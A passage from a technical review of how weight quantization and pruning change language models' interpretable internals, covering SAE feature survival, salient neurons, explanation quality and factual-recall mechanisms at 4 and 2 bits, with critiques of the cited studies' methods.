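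A likely cause is the beginning-of-text token, a marker that opens the input. Sathyanarayanan and Xu put one at the start of every window. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured 8.05 for Gemma-2-2B with the token and 57.1 without it. Duan doesn't mention the token, and 46.4 is much closer to the result without it. This is an inference from the numbers, and checking Duan's code or rerunning the measurement could confirm or refute it.

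Gemma's dependence on this token is consistent with the previous section. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-2-2B only when the token was present. When they kept the token but zeroed the massive activations, perplexity rose to 101.7. So without the token, Gemma seems to lack constants that its later layers rely on.

A small gain in a model in this state is weak evidence about the model in normal use. A perplexity of 46.4 corresponds to an average loss of 3.84, and 8.73 to a loss of 2.17. Rounding to 7 bits lowered the loss by 0.07, about 4% of the gap between them. When a model's predictions are already far off, a slight disturbance may improve them a little by chance. The effect is at least repeatable, since perplexity fell by 6.3% to 6.7% in all five random samples of the text. Duan suggests that 7-bit rounding may act as mild regularization but doesn't test this.

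Pythia's perplexity never improved. It rose by 2.3% at 7 bits, where about one feature in seven had degraded, and by 14.7% at 6 bits. This supports the weaker claim that features can change noticeably when perplexity rises by an amount many developers would accept. Perplexity also understates the loss of facts, as a later section describes.

The missing token affects the survival figures less directly. Duan ran the original and the rounded Gemma in the same way, so comparing them is fair. But the comparison measures how features survive in a model that is working badly, and may also reflect which features are active in such a model. Survival with the token could be higher or lower. Pythia's similar curve suggests that the gradual decline, at least, is not due only to the missing token. The whole project took about 24 hours on A100 graphics cards, so repeating the Gemma part with the token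 would take little computing time.

### Strong features survive best

Duan also used a logistic regression to predict, from the original model alone, which features would survive at 6 bits. Its four inputs were how rarely a feature is active, its mean strength, its peak strength, and its concentration (the peak divided by the mean). Given one feature that survived and one that didn't, the regression ranked the survivor higher 92% of the time in Pythia and 97% in Gemma, compared with 50% for guessing. This probability is called the AUC.

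Peak strength was the best single clue.

| Model | Survival at 6 bits, weakest quarter by peak | Strongest quarter by peak |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 13% | 96% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5% | 92% |

The noise formula predicts this. If rounding adds roughly the same amount of noise to many features, only those with a large signal keep a high correlation. A developer can check the peak strength of an important feature before quantizing.

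Rarer features were more likely to survive, and rarity had the largest coefficient in the regression, but Duan cautions against reading it as the main cause because the inputs are correlated. On the logarithmic scale Duan used, concentration is by definition peak minus mean, so one of the four inputs adds no information. The mean covers all tokens, including those where the feature is off, so if two features have the same mean, the rarer one must be stronger when active. The rarity coefficient may therefore be another sign that strength matters.

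### The same features fail under pruning

Pruning compresses a model by setting some weights to zero. To compare it with rounding, Duan removed the smallest 17.5% of weights in Pythia and 16.25% in Gemma, which brought each model's perplexity close to its level under 6-bit rounding. Of the features that failed to survive under at least one method, 86% in Pythia and 79% in Gemma failed under both (the Jaccard overlap).

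In Gemma, the overlap of 0.79 between the features that failed under rounding and those that failed under pruning is about as high as it could have been. Rounding caused 48.7% of features to fail and pruning 61.4%, so the overlap would be 48.7 / 61.4, or 0.79, if every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. The two methods ranked the features by damage in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Duan didn't add random noise of the same size as a control. If weak features are the easiest to disturb, noise might well cause the same features to fail.

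Duan's study builds on *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), in which Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó pruned three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They tested survival differently, by training new SAEs on each pruned model. They counted a feature as surviving if it and some feature in the new SAE were each other's closest match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions.

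With 30% of weights removed, 79.4% of Gemma-2-2B's features survived Wanda pruning, but only 21.3% survived magnitude pruning. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also accounts for the typical size of each weight's input activations. AWQ also uses activation sizes, so it may preserve more features than RTN, though neither study tested this.

Borobia and colleagues also found that rare features survived much more often than frequent ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% magnitude pruning, 76.0% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 14.6% of the most frequent fifth. They found a strong trend in this direction in 15 of 17 conditions. They suggest that frequent features represent generic information and depend on weights that many other features share, so pruning is more likely to affect them.

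The size of this difference between rare and frequent features is doubtful, because it could partly come from how the SAEs were trained. In the pruning study, two SAEs trained on the same unpruned model from different random starts shared only 1% to 4% of their features. The study cites the much higher match rates between original and pruned models, often 50% to 80%, as proof of a real pruning effect. But those rates probably depend on giving both SAEs the same random start. A rare feature gets few updates during training, so it may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs and count as a match. Duan avoided this problem by never retraining the SAE and still found that frequent features failed more often, so the pattern itself is probably real.

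### Reusing an SAE or training a new one

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would help if a model's SAEs also worked on compressed copies of it. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, tested this on GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B after removing half of each model's weights with Wanda. On the pruned models, they compared the original SAEs with SAEs trained from scratch, and also tried pruning the original SAEs. The table shows their results for layer 12 of Gemma.

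| Where the SAE reads | Variance explained, reused SAE | Variance explained, new SAE | Active features per token, reused | Active features per token, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 80.2% | 85.9% | 89 | 2,835 |
| MLP output | 63.1% | 75.0% | 128 | 4,514 |
| Residual stream | 86.7% | 88.3% | 82 | 4,659 |

The reused SAEs reconstructed the activations slightly to moderately less well than the new ones, but in the residual stream they harmed the model's predictions less. The pruned model had a loss of 3.125. This rose to 3.234 when the reused SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, and to 3.297 when the new SAE's reconstruction did.

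Another test, RAVEL, edits the features for one attribute, such as a city's country, and checks whether that attribute changes while others stay the same. At the MLP output, the reused SAE scored higher than the new one on all six attributes, for example 0.55 against 0.19 for a city's country. In the residual stream, the new SAE scored higher on the three attributes of cities, and the reused one on the three attributes of Nobel laureates.

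Gupte and colleagues conclude that retraining may be unnecessary. The last column of the table is a reason to be skeptical, because it shows that the new SAEs were hardly sparse, with thousands of features active at each token. An SAE can easily reconstruct an activation with that many active features, but it is hard to find one that stands for one thing. A properly sparse new SAE might have beaten the reused one on every test. The comparison at the MLP output is also flawed, because the model's loss before inserting any SAE was 5.056 in the reused SAE's run and 3.125 in the new one's.

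Pruning a quarter of the original SAE's weights changed its scores very little. In the residual stream, it explained 86.7% of the variance both before and after pruning. The tables don't include the original SAE's scores on the unpruned model, so we can't tell how much compressing the model lowered them. The study leaves quantized models to future work.

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the official SAEs for Gemma 3 4B and 12B to quantized versions of those models. It quantizes the models with widely used software, to 8 bits with LLM.int8() and to 4 bits with NF4, and measures the share of variance that the SAEs fail to explain.

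| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Rise in loss at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.42% | 0.41% | 0.44% | 2.7% |

The SAEs reconstructed the quantized models' activations almost as well as the original models', even though quantization shifted the activations by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAEs' own reconstruction error.

The post compares the SAE's output only with the quantized model's own activations, so reconstruction can be good even if the active features differ from those in the original model, as the post acknowledges. Duan compares the same features before and after quantization, but in smaller models and with a cruder quantizer, so the two results don't contradict each other.

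Borobia and colleagues removed half of Gemma 3 1B's weights with Wanda. This broke the model, raising its perplexity from 64 to 34,020, but the official SAE's unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%. They take this as evidence that existing SAEs remain usable on models pruned this way. A more cautious reading is that unexplained variance can't distinguish a working model from a broken one.

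One possible reason is that variance depends on squared values, so a few huge activations can dominate it. Owen and colleagues report that Gemma 3 has massive activations that exceed 65,536, the limit of the FP16 format. An SAE that reconstructs those few values well can get a good score even if it gets much of the rest wrong.

Other overall measures have similar problems. Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations at one layer and compared them with the originals using centered kernel alignment, a common similarity score with a maximum of 1. At one setting, the score was still 0.916 even though perplexity had risen more than seven-million-fold. They also compared rounding with random noise of the same size, and in about half of the pairs the more damaged version scored higher.

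### Does the model depend on the damaged features?

A feature can change without affecting the model's behavior. Duan ran no causal tests, such as ablating features or steering with them, and names these as the next step.

For each model, Borobia and colleagues took the 100 features that survived pruning best and the 100 that survived worst, ablated them one at a time, and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. In Gemma 3 1B, the average change was 0.695 for the first group and 0.696 for the second, and the other models showed equally small differences. They conclude that how well a feature survives pruning does not predict its importance.

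However, their procedure may have hidden a difference. To remove a feature, they replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that feature, then compared the output with the original model's. The SAEs they trained for Gemma 3 left about 37% of the variance unexplained, so most of the change in output could come from the poor reconstruction, which is the same whichever feature they removed. Comparing the output with that of a run that used the full reconstruction would isolate the feature's effect.

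Sathyanarayanan and Xu have somewhat better evidence, though it is for activation rounding. They found that 4-bit rounding lowered total feature strength by about 2.3%, because it rounded small values to zero, while random noise of the same size raised it by 2.2%. Restoring the most damaged features to their full-precision values reversed most of the increase in perplexity, and more than restoring random features did. Setting the damaged features to zero made perplexity worse. This suggests that they carry information the model uses, at least for predicting text.

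The most damaged features in this test were mostly the most active ones. This is compatible with Duan's finding that strong features survive, because Duan's correlation measures whether a feature keeps its pattern, while Sathyanarayanan and Xu measure the total amount of change. A strong feature can lose the most in total and still keep its pattern. Restoring strong features may therefore help simply because they are strong.

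Moderate damage to single features might also matter more when a task needs several of them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) finds that small, heavily quantized models still write rare words that they can no longer define. It hypothesizes that a single blurred feature is enough to produce a word, while a definition combines many, but it leaves analysis of the models' internals to future work. As a rough illustration, if a definition needed five features and each survived independently at Gemma's 6-bit rate of 51%, all five would survive less than 4% of the time.

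## Neurons and explanations in quantized models

Most models have no public SAEs, so researchers often study a model's own neurons instead. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) compared neurons in full-precision and quantized models and found no drastic change that should discourage people from using quantized ones. However, its evidence is mostly counts, which can stay the same even when the neurons being counted change.

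The study used five models with roughly 3 to 7 billion parameters, quantized to 4 bits with NF4 and to 8 bits with LLM.int8(). The tasks had one-word answers, such as the true-or-false questions of BoolQ. The analysis covered MLP neurons in the first, middle and last layers. Quantization usually lowered accuracy by 1–4%, but 8-bit Phi-2 lost 17% on movie reviews and 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% on toxic comments.

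### Calibration, dead neurons and redundant neurons

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Singh and Sajjad sorted the predictions by confidence, split them into $R$ groups of equal size, and averaged the gap between accuracy and confidence over the groups and the $K$ possible answers:

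$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\left|\mathrm{acc}(r,k)-\mathrm{conf}(r,k)\right|$$

Quantization had no consistent effect on this error, which stayed the same or rose in both Qwen2.5 models but tended to fall in Mistral-7B. Average confidence usually dropped slightly at 4 bits, with the largest drops in Llama-2-7B (13% on toxic comments and 11% on questions about everyday physics).

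A dead neuron stays at or near zero on every input. Singh and Sajjad set the cutoff at exactly zero for OPT-6.7B, which they added because it uses ReLU, and at within 0.1 of zero for the other models. In the first layer, 23.35% of OPT-6.7B's neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43% at 4 bits. For Phi-2, the figures were 21.51% and 21.46%. The other models had almost no dead neurons at any precision.

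This stability isn't surprising. A neuron adds up thousands of products, so rounding the weights shifts its value a little but rarely holds it at zero on every input. Dead neurons also contribute the least to the output, so their number is weak evidence of how quantization affects the neurons that contribute more.

Two neurons count as redundant if their activations have a correlation above 0.8, ignoring the sign. Singh and Sajjad expected rounding to create more redundant pairs by mapping different values to the same one. The number of pairs rose in Llama-2-7B, from 21,644 at 16 bits to 24,124 at 8 bits and 23,315 at 4 bits, but fell in Phi-2, from 907,352 to 748,867 and 781,583.

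Counting pairs exaggerates these changes, because a group of $n$ similar neurons contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. If all of Phi-2's redundant pairs came from one such group, 8-bit quantization would have shrunk it only from about 1,350 neurons to 1,220.

### Salient neurons in small and large models

Singh and Sajjad used integrated gradients to find the neurons that matter most for an answer. This method moves gradually from a neutral baseline to the real input and adds up how strongly the output responds to each neuron along the way. They called a neuron salient for a prompt if its score was above 80% of the highest score in its layer. They applied this rule to each neuron's score at the most important token, its total score over all tokens, and its maximum score over all tokens, and counted the neurons that were salient at least once on BoolQ.

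| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Change from 16 to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 966 | 1,154 | 1,104 | +14% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4,693 | 5,100 | 4,942 | +5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,280 | 1,279 | 1,393 | +9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4,111 | 3,878 | 3,765 | −8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,487 | 1,479 | 1,113 | −25% |

Quantization increases the number of salient neurons in the two small models and decreases it in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding noise forces small models to spread computation over more neurons. Larger models may already spread it widely at full precision, and rounding may reduce that spread. Llama-2-7B doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because its MLP layers are only as wide as those of Qwen2.5-3B (11,008 neurons, compared with 14,336 in Mistral-7B and 18,944 in Qwen2.5-7B).

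The size effect looks less general in the counts for single layers. In the first layer, 4-bit rounding raised the number of salient neurons in both small models and lowered it in all three 7B models, including Llama-2-7B. Mistral-7B's count fell from 513 to 142, which accounts for nearly all of its total drop. But in the middle layer, where most of the salient neurons are, 8-bit rounding raised the count in all five models. Results from five models on one task are weak evidence for a rule about size.

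The counting rule is also sensitive to a single neuron. Suppose three neurons have scores of 10, 7 and 7. The cutoff is 8, so only the first is salient. If rounding lowers its score to 8, the cutoff drops to 6.4 and all three become salient, even though the other two scores haven't changed.

Researchers therefore can't assume that the number of salient neurons they find at one precision holds at another. Mistral-7B's first layer relies on far fewer neurons at 4 bits than at 16 bits, but the difference goes the other way in Phi-2, so no fixed correction would work for both. In every model and at every precision, however, the middle layer had the most salient neurons and the last layer the fewest.

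### Equal counts with different neurons

Llama-2-7B had 1,280 salient neurons at 16 bits and 1,279 at 8 bits. They could be almost exactly the same neurons or entirely different ones. If two sets of sizes $a$ and $b$ come from the same $N$ neurons, the number they share can be anything in the range

$$\max(0,\; a+b-N) \;\le\; \text{shared} \;\le\; \min(a,b)$$

The three layers contain 33,024 neurons, so the two sets could share anywhere from 0 to 1,279. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 50. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to accuracy. If a model and its quantized copy each answer 60% of questions correctly, they can both be right on anywhere from 20% to 60% of the questions.

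A better test would start by listing the salient or dead neurons in each version and checking whether they overlap more than chance would predict. The comparison is easy because quantization doesn't change the neurons' positions. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) compares the most active neurons this way and finds high overlap at 4 bits but little at 2 bits, as the next section describes.

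Overlap alone isn't enough, because a neuron can stay on the list after quantization but respond to different things. The next step would be to run both versions on the same text and correlate each neuron's activations, as *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* does for SAE features. A neuron that is active on the same tokens may still affect the answer less if the layers that use its output have changed, so the last step would be to ablate the neuron in both versions and compare the effect on each answer.

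The ablation step matters because other components can take over when one is damaged. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used a deliberately crude method to quantize ten attention heads of Pythia-410M to 4 bits. These heads help the model retrieve the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary. Their direct contribution to the gap between the two names fell by 1.70 logits, but the gap itself fell by only 0.54 because the rest of the model made up the other 1.16. The change in the output therefore understated the damage to these heads.

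Larger models seem to compensate less. When Gupta and colleagues ablated enough of these heads to remove 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered all of that and Pythia-12B recovered only about a quarter.

### Explanations from quantized models

In *Through a Compressed Lens*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' explanations and analyses of their internals hold up after quantization. They used GPTQ and bitsandbytes at 4 and 8 bits, and AWQ at 4 bits, mainly on Qwen2.5 models from 7B to 72B. Their main result is that whether quantization improved or worsened results depended on the quantizer, the explanation method and how it was scored.

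The natural language explanations show this most clearly. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their answers. BARTScore measures how closely an explanation matches one written by a person, while TIGERScore uses a language model to find errors and subtracts points for them. On both scales, scores closer to zero are better.

| Qwen2.5-32B | BARTScore | TIGERScore |
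|---|---|---|
| Full precision | −7.68 | −0.44 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | −6.61 | −0.56 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | −9.91 | −0.27 |

By BARTScore, GPTQ improved the explanations and AWQ made them worse. By TIGERScore, it was the other way round.

Counterfactual examples are small edits to an input that change the model's prediction. The model writes them itself, and they are usually scored by how often the prediction actually changes. For Qwen2.5-7B, this rate was 82.0% at full precision and 72.0–76.6% after quantization. A follow-up paper, *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026), reports 64.8% at full precision and 65.4–68.6% after quantization for the same model and dataset. The texts' perplexities are identical in the two papers, so the counterfactuals are probably the same, and the drop probably became a small gain only because the scoring changed.

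The memorization analysis gave a more consistent result. It measures how many facts a model recalls and identifies which neurons raise the probability of the right answer. Rounding Qwen2.5-7B to 4 bits lowered recall from 63.3% to between 60.1% and 60.7%, while rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing. For four types of fact where recall dropped notably, the neurons' contributions fell most in the last two layers.

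Wang, Wang and colleagues say they tracked the 300 neurons that contribute most at full precision. However, their layer-by-layer plot counts every neuron above the score of the 300th, and different neurons could pass that cutoff in each version of the model. The plot therefore has the same weakness as Singh and Sajjad's counts.

The 4-bit GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B was broken. It recalled 25.2% of facts, compared with 73.1% at full precision and over 70% for the other 4-bit versions. However, it scored higher than the full-precision model on the sentence task, 78.5% against 69.5%, so a developer who checked only that task would have missed the problem.

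Latent multi-hop reasoning means combining two facts without writing down the intermediate step. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to work out internally that the singer is Stevie Wonder. AWQ lowered accuracy on such prompts from 18.1% to 14.7% in Qwen2.5-32B, while 4-bit GPTQ raised it from 9.2% to 11.1% in the 72B model. Most of the accuracy loss was in the first step (finding the singer, in this example), where accuracy fell by up to 30% in relative terms.

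At full precision, the 72B model scored less than half as well as the 7B model (20.6%), so the test may partly measure how a model phrases its answer. For the three smaller models, the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes versions have scores that match to two decimal places on both single steps and on the combined question. Different rounding is unlikely to produce these matches. A repeated run or a copying error seems more likely, so the conclusion that 8-bit bitsandbytes preserves this ability best is doubtful.

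### What human raters thought

Wang, Wang and colleagues also asked 48 native English speakers to rate the trustworthiness and coherence of explanations and counterfactuals from three Qwen2.5 models on a scale from 1 to 5. Quantized versions scored higher than the original in five of 36 comparisons. For example, the coherence rating of the 72B model's explanations rose from 3.50 to 3.71 with AWQ.

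These gains are too small to mean much. The largest was 0.21 points, and each average rests on about 30 ratings, assuming the 15 items each person rated were spread evenly. The losses are more convincing. On average, ratings fell by about 0.7 points for counterfactuals and 0.3 for explanations, and the coherence of the 72B model's counterfactuals fell from 4.30 to 2.61 with 4-bit GPTQ.

The 2025 paper presents the ratings as mixed evidence. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues conclude from the same ratings that quantization makes explanations considerably less coherent and trustworthy. Their conclusion fits the numbers better. They also had three language models rate the same items and found no significant correlation with the human ratings, so automated judges are a poor substitute for human raters here.

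### Faithfulness and input attributions

A coherent explanation can still be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what led to the model's answer. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues tested for this by adding a hint, such as a suggested answer, to the prompt. If the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation doesn't mention the hint, the explanation is unfaithful.

Across six models and three datasets, quantization lowered the share of faithful explanations by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Without the broken 14B model, the average drop is about 1.6 points.

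This average is small because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. With 4-bit bitsandbytes, 8.2% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful and 6.4% went the other way, so almost 15% changed status for a net loss of under 2 points.

Wang, Feldhus and colleagues also asked the models which input words had mattered for their answers. Only 36–62% of the replies were faithful at full precision, and quantization lowered that share in 24 of 28 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points. These replies are the models' own reports, which can differ from attributions that a researcher computes.

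The closest item-by-item test of computed attributions uses image classifiers. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) used LIME to map the image areas that the original and quantized networks relied on, then correlated the maps image by image. LIME alters parts of an image and records how the prediction changes.

| Network | Correlation at 8 bits | Correlation at 4 bits |
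|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

EfficientNet-B0 remained competitive in accuracy at 8 bits even though its maps had little in common with the originals. Architectures differ so much that a result from one network is a poor guide to another, and an even poorer guide to a language model. Singh and Sajjad already computed attributions for every input token to find the salient neurons, so running this test on language models by correlating those attributions between precisions would take little extra computation.

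## Factual recall at four bits and at two bits

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared the same neurons, attention patterns and token positions before and after quantization, and intervened in both versions of the model. They conclude that 4-bit and 2-bit models get facts wrong for different reasons. At 4 bits, the model still looks up a fact in its usual way, but accumulated rounding error blurs the result (signal degradation). At 2 bits, the components that do the lookup stop working (computation collapse). If this is right, researchers can learn how the original model recalls a fact by studying a 4-bit copy, but not a 2-bit one.

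### Facts that survive 4 bits and facts that don't

The main model is Llama-3.1-8B, with its weights quantized to 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits using GPTQ. The facts come from Pararel, a dataset with 39 types of relation. Each prompt stops just before the answer, as in "The capital of France is", so the next token shows whether the model recalls the fact.

Zhou and colleagues took the facts that each of four models answered correctly at 16 bits and split them into a robust set, which the model's 4-bit version also got right, and a failure set, which the 4-bit version got wrong.

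| Model | Correct at 16 bits | Robust set | Failure set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 5,661 | 2,116 (27%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 3,558 | 497 (12%) |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 3,787 | 507 (12%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 5,601 | 774 (12%) |

Most of the tests use the failure set, where the 4-bit model's accuracy is zero by construction. Some of these facts are probably borderline, and the model would have recalled them with slightly different rounding errors. On Llama's failure set, 4-bit AWQ got 28% right without any repair.

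When the 4-bit model is wrong, the correct answer is usually still among its top few candidates. At 2 bits, the correct answer typically ranks in the thousands, and the model outputs common tokens such as "the" or a period.

### Reading the answer off each layer

The logit lens shows how an answer develops inside a model. It takes the residual stream $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$ and treats it as if it were the final one:

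$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, h^{(l)})$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's vector into logits, and softmax turns logits into probabilities.

On the robust set, the correct answer's probability at 4 bits closely follows the 16-bit curve. On the failure set, the answer still emerges in the middle-to-late layers, but more weakly, and other tokens overtake it. At 2 bits, its probability stays near zero in every layer.

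The lens can only detect information that is already in the form the last layer uses. A flat curve therefore doesn't prove that the 2-bit model has no trace of the fact. Interventions are a better test of whether it does.

### Patching and zeroing

Zhou and colleagues ran the same prompt through both versions of the model and copied single activations from the original into the quantized one. For layer $l$ and token position $t$, they replaced the quantized model's residual stream with the full-precision one,

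$$h_Q^{(l,t)} \leftarrow h_{FP}^{(l,t)}$$

and measured how much the correct answer's probability rose.

At 4 bits, patching the last token of the subject ("France" in the example) in the early layers clearly helped, so the later layers can evidently use a clean input. Earlier work on full-precision models had found that models retrieve facts about the subject at this token. At 2 bits, patching the subject had no such effect, so the later layers seem unable to pass the information on.

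The second test measured how much the correct answer's probability fell when the residual stream was set to zero at one position and layer. The 4-bit model depended on the same subject token and layers as the 16-bit original, but the effects were much smaller, reaching about 0.12 compared with 0.40. The 2-bit model showed no clear pattern.

The zeroing result at 2 bits is weak evidence because a probability that starts near zero can't fall much further. The same limit probably explains part of the drop from 0.40 to 0.12, since the failure set consists of facts to which the 4-bit model gives a low probability. Patching doesn't have this problem because a low probability can still rise.

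### Attention patterns

A model could fail because its attention is spread too thinly or because it is focused on the wrong tokens. Normalized entropy measures the spread. For head $h$ at token $t$, with attention pattern $A_{h,t}$, it is

$$E(h,t) = \frac{H(A_{h,t})}{\log_2(t+1)}$$

where $H$ is Shannon entropy. The value is 0 if all the attention is on one token and 1 if it is spread evenly. To detect a change of focus, Zhou and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the full-precision pattern $P_{FP}$ and the quantized one $P_Q$:

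$$\mathrm{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_{FP}\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P_Q\,\|\,M)$$

$M$ is the average of the two patterns, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far one distribution is from another. The divergence is 0 if the patterns are identical.

At 4 bits, entropy was only slightly higher than at 16 bits. At 2 bits, entropy was high in every layer and the divergence rose sharply, so attention was less focused and fell on different tokens.

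Averages over heads can hide changes in individual heads, especially when many heads attend mostly to the first token at any precision. Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026), in *Global Ranks Survive, Selected Heads Shift*, compared heads one by one in three small models before and after 4-bit NF4 quantization. They scored each head by the average attention from later tokens to the first token, using 500 web texts of about 4,096 tokens, and tracked the top 10% of heads.

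| Model | Rank correlation, all heads | Top heads that stayed in the top 10% | Lowest rank correlation within a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.980 | 26 of 34 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.990 | 30 of 34 | 0.587 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.983 | 46 of 52 | 0.929 |

The overall ranking hardly changed, mainly because some layers attend to the first token far more than others. Within a layer, the order can change completely, as it did in the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Sampling noise doesn't explain the changes in the top group, because 4-bit rankings from two halves of the texts agreed much more closely.

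A list of sink heads from one precision is therefore mostly right at the other, but not reliable for any particular head. The list also depends on the text. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, switching from web pages to long question-answering documents changed the top group more than rounding did. Chen and colleagues compared NF4 weights with FP16 computation against a BF16 original, so a small part of the change may come from using FP16 instead of BF16. They didn't test whether the changes affect the models' answers.

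### MLP neurons and their outputs

In Llama models, each MLP neuron has a gate. For an input $x$, the neurons' activations $k$ and the layer's output $v$ are

$$k = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_{gate}\,x) \odot (W_{up}\,x), \qquad v = W_{down}\,k$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. SiLU passes large positive values almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the sign of the gate's input roughly decides whether the neuron is on.

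At the last subject token, Zhou and colleagues found that over 30% of the gate inputs changed sign at 2 bits, while the signs were largely stable at 4 bits. If the signs were random, about half would change. Some flips are harmless because the value was already close to zero, so the researchers also checked whether the most active 1% of neurons stayed the same. The Jaccard index (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either) remained high at 4 bits and fell to about 0.1 at 2 bits.

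Each MLP layer in Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, so the top 1% is 143 neurons. An index of 0.1 means that the two sets share about 26 neurons, whereas two random sets would share one or two. The 2-bit model therefore activates mostly the wrong neurons, but the overlap is well above chance.

The MLP outputs differ just as much between the two settings. Their cosine similarity to the original model's outputs was about 0.8 at 4 bits, even on facts the model got wrong, and near zero at 2 bits. A similarity of 0.8 is still a sizable error, since the part of the output perpendicular to the original is three quarters as large as the part along it.

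Two further tests compared the residual stream across many prompts. In one, which used centered kernel alignment, the 4-bit model's layers still resembled the matching layers of the original, but the 2-bit model's did not. As an earlier section described, this score can stay high in a badly damaged model, so the low score at 2 bits is more informative than the high one at 4 bits.

The other test took the 50 directions along which each model's activations vary most and measured how far the two sets of directions overlap:

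$$\mathrm{Sim} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i\!\left(V_{FP}^{\top} V_Q\right)^2, \qquad k = 50$$

The columns of $V_{FP}$ and $V_Q$ are the two models' directions, and $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of their product. The score is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space. It was above 0.8 at 4 bits and near zero at 2 bits.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the main directions of the error (quantized minus original activations) with the main directions of the original activations. The overlap was about 0.3 at 4 bits and 0.8 at 2 bits, which they interpret as 2-bit error directly interfering with the model's main features. But if the 2-bit activations are mostly unrelated to the original ones, subtracting the original activations is enough to put their directions into the error. The high overlap would then be another sign of the same collapse, not an explanation of it.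 The 4-bit error isn't purely random, since two random sets of 50 directions in 4,096 dimensions would have an overlap of about 0.01, far below 0.3.

### Where the damage starts

To locate the source of the errors, Zhou and colleagues quantized the first layer, then the first two, and so on, leaving the later layers at 16 bits. At 4 bits, accuracy on the failure set dropped sharply after the first few layers in Llama and Mistral, but declined steadily across the whole model in Qwen3 and Gemma-2. At 2 bits, the early losses in Llama were much larger.

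| Layers of Llama-3.1-8B at 2 bits | Accuracy, robust set | Accuracy, failure set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| First only | 65.5% | 15.0% |
| First 2 | 41.7% | 5.3% |
| First 3 | 24.7% | 2.5% |
| First 4 | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| First 6 | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The robust set suggests that 2-bit rounding destroys the signal more gradually, not all at once as they infer. One 2-bit layer leaves about two thirds of the facts intact, and each of the next two removes a little over a third of what remains. The damage seems to build up very quickly, so the difference between 4 and 2 bits may be partly one of degree.

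Rounding one type of weight at a time, in all layers, shows which components are fragile. The query and key weights determine where a head attends, and the value weights determine what it reads there. The table gives accuracy on the failure set.

| Rounded weights | Llama, 4 bits | Qwen3, 4 bits | Llama, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| All MLP weights | 38.0% | 49.3% | 0% |
| All attention weights | 53.9% | 46.9% | 9.4% |
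| Query and key only | 89.7% | 71.0% | 48.9% |
| Value only | 54.4% | 69.0% | 21.1% |

With 2-bit query and key weights throughout, Llama still recalls almost half of its most fragile facts. This doesn't fit well with the paper's claim that no component remains robust at 2 bits. It also suggests that the scattered attention in the full 2-bit model comes largely from corrupted inputs and less from rounding the query and key weights.

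Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, found a similar role for inputs in 3-bit models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They selected the 10% of 10,000 web texts whose loss rose most under quantization, and patched full-precision activations into the upper half of the layers. The table shows perplexity on these texts with AWQ.

| Model | 16 bits | 3 bits | MLP outputs patched | Gate outputs patched | Attention outputs patched |
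|---|---|---|---|---|---|
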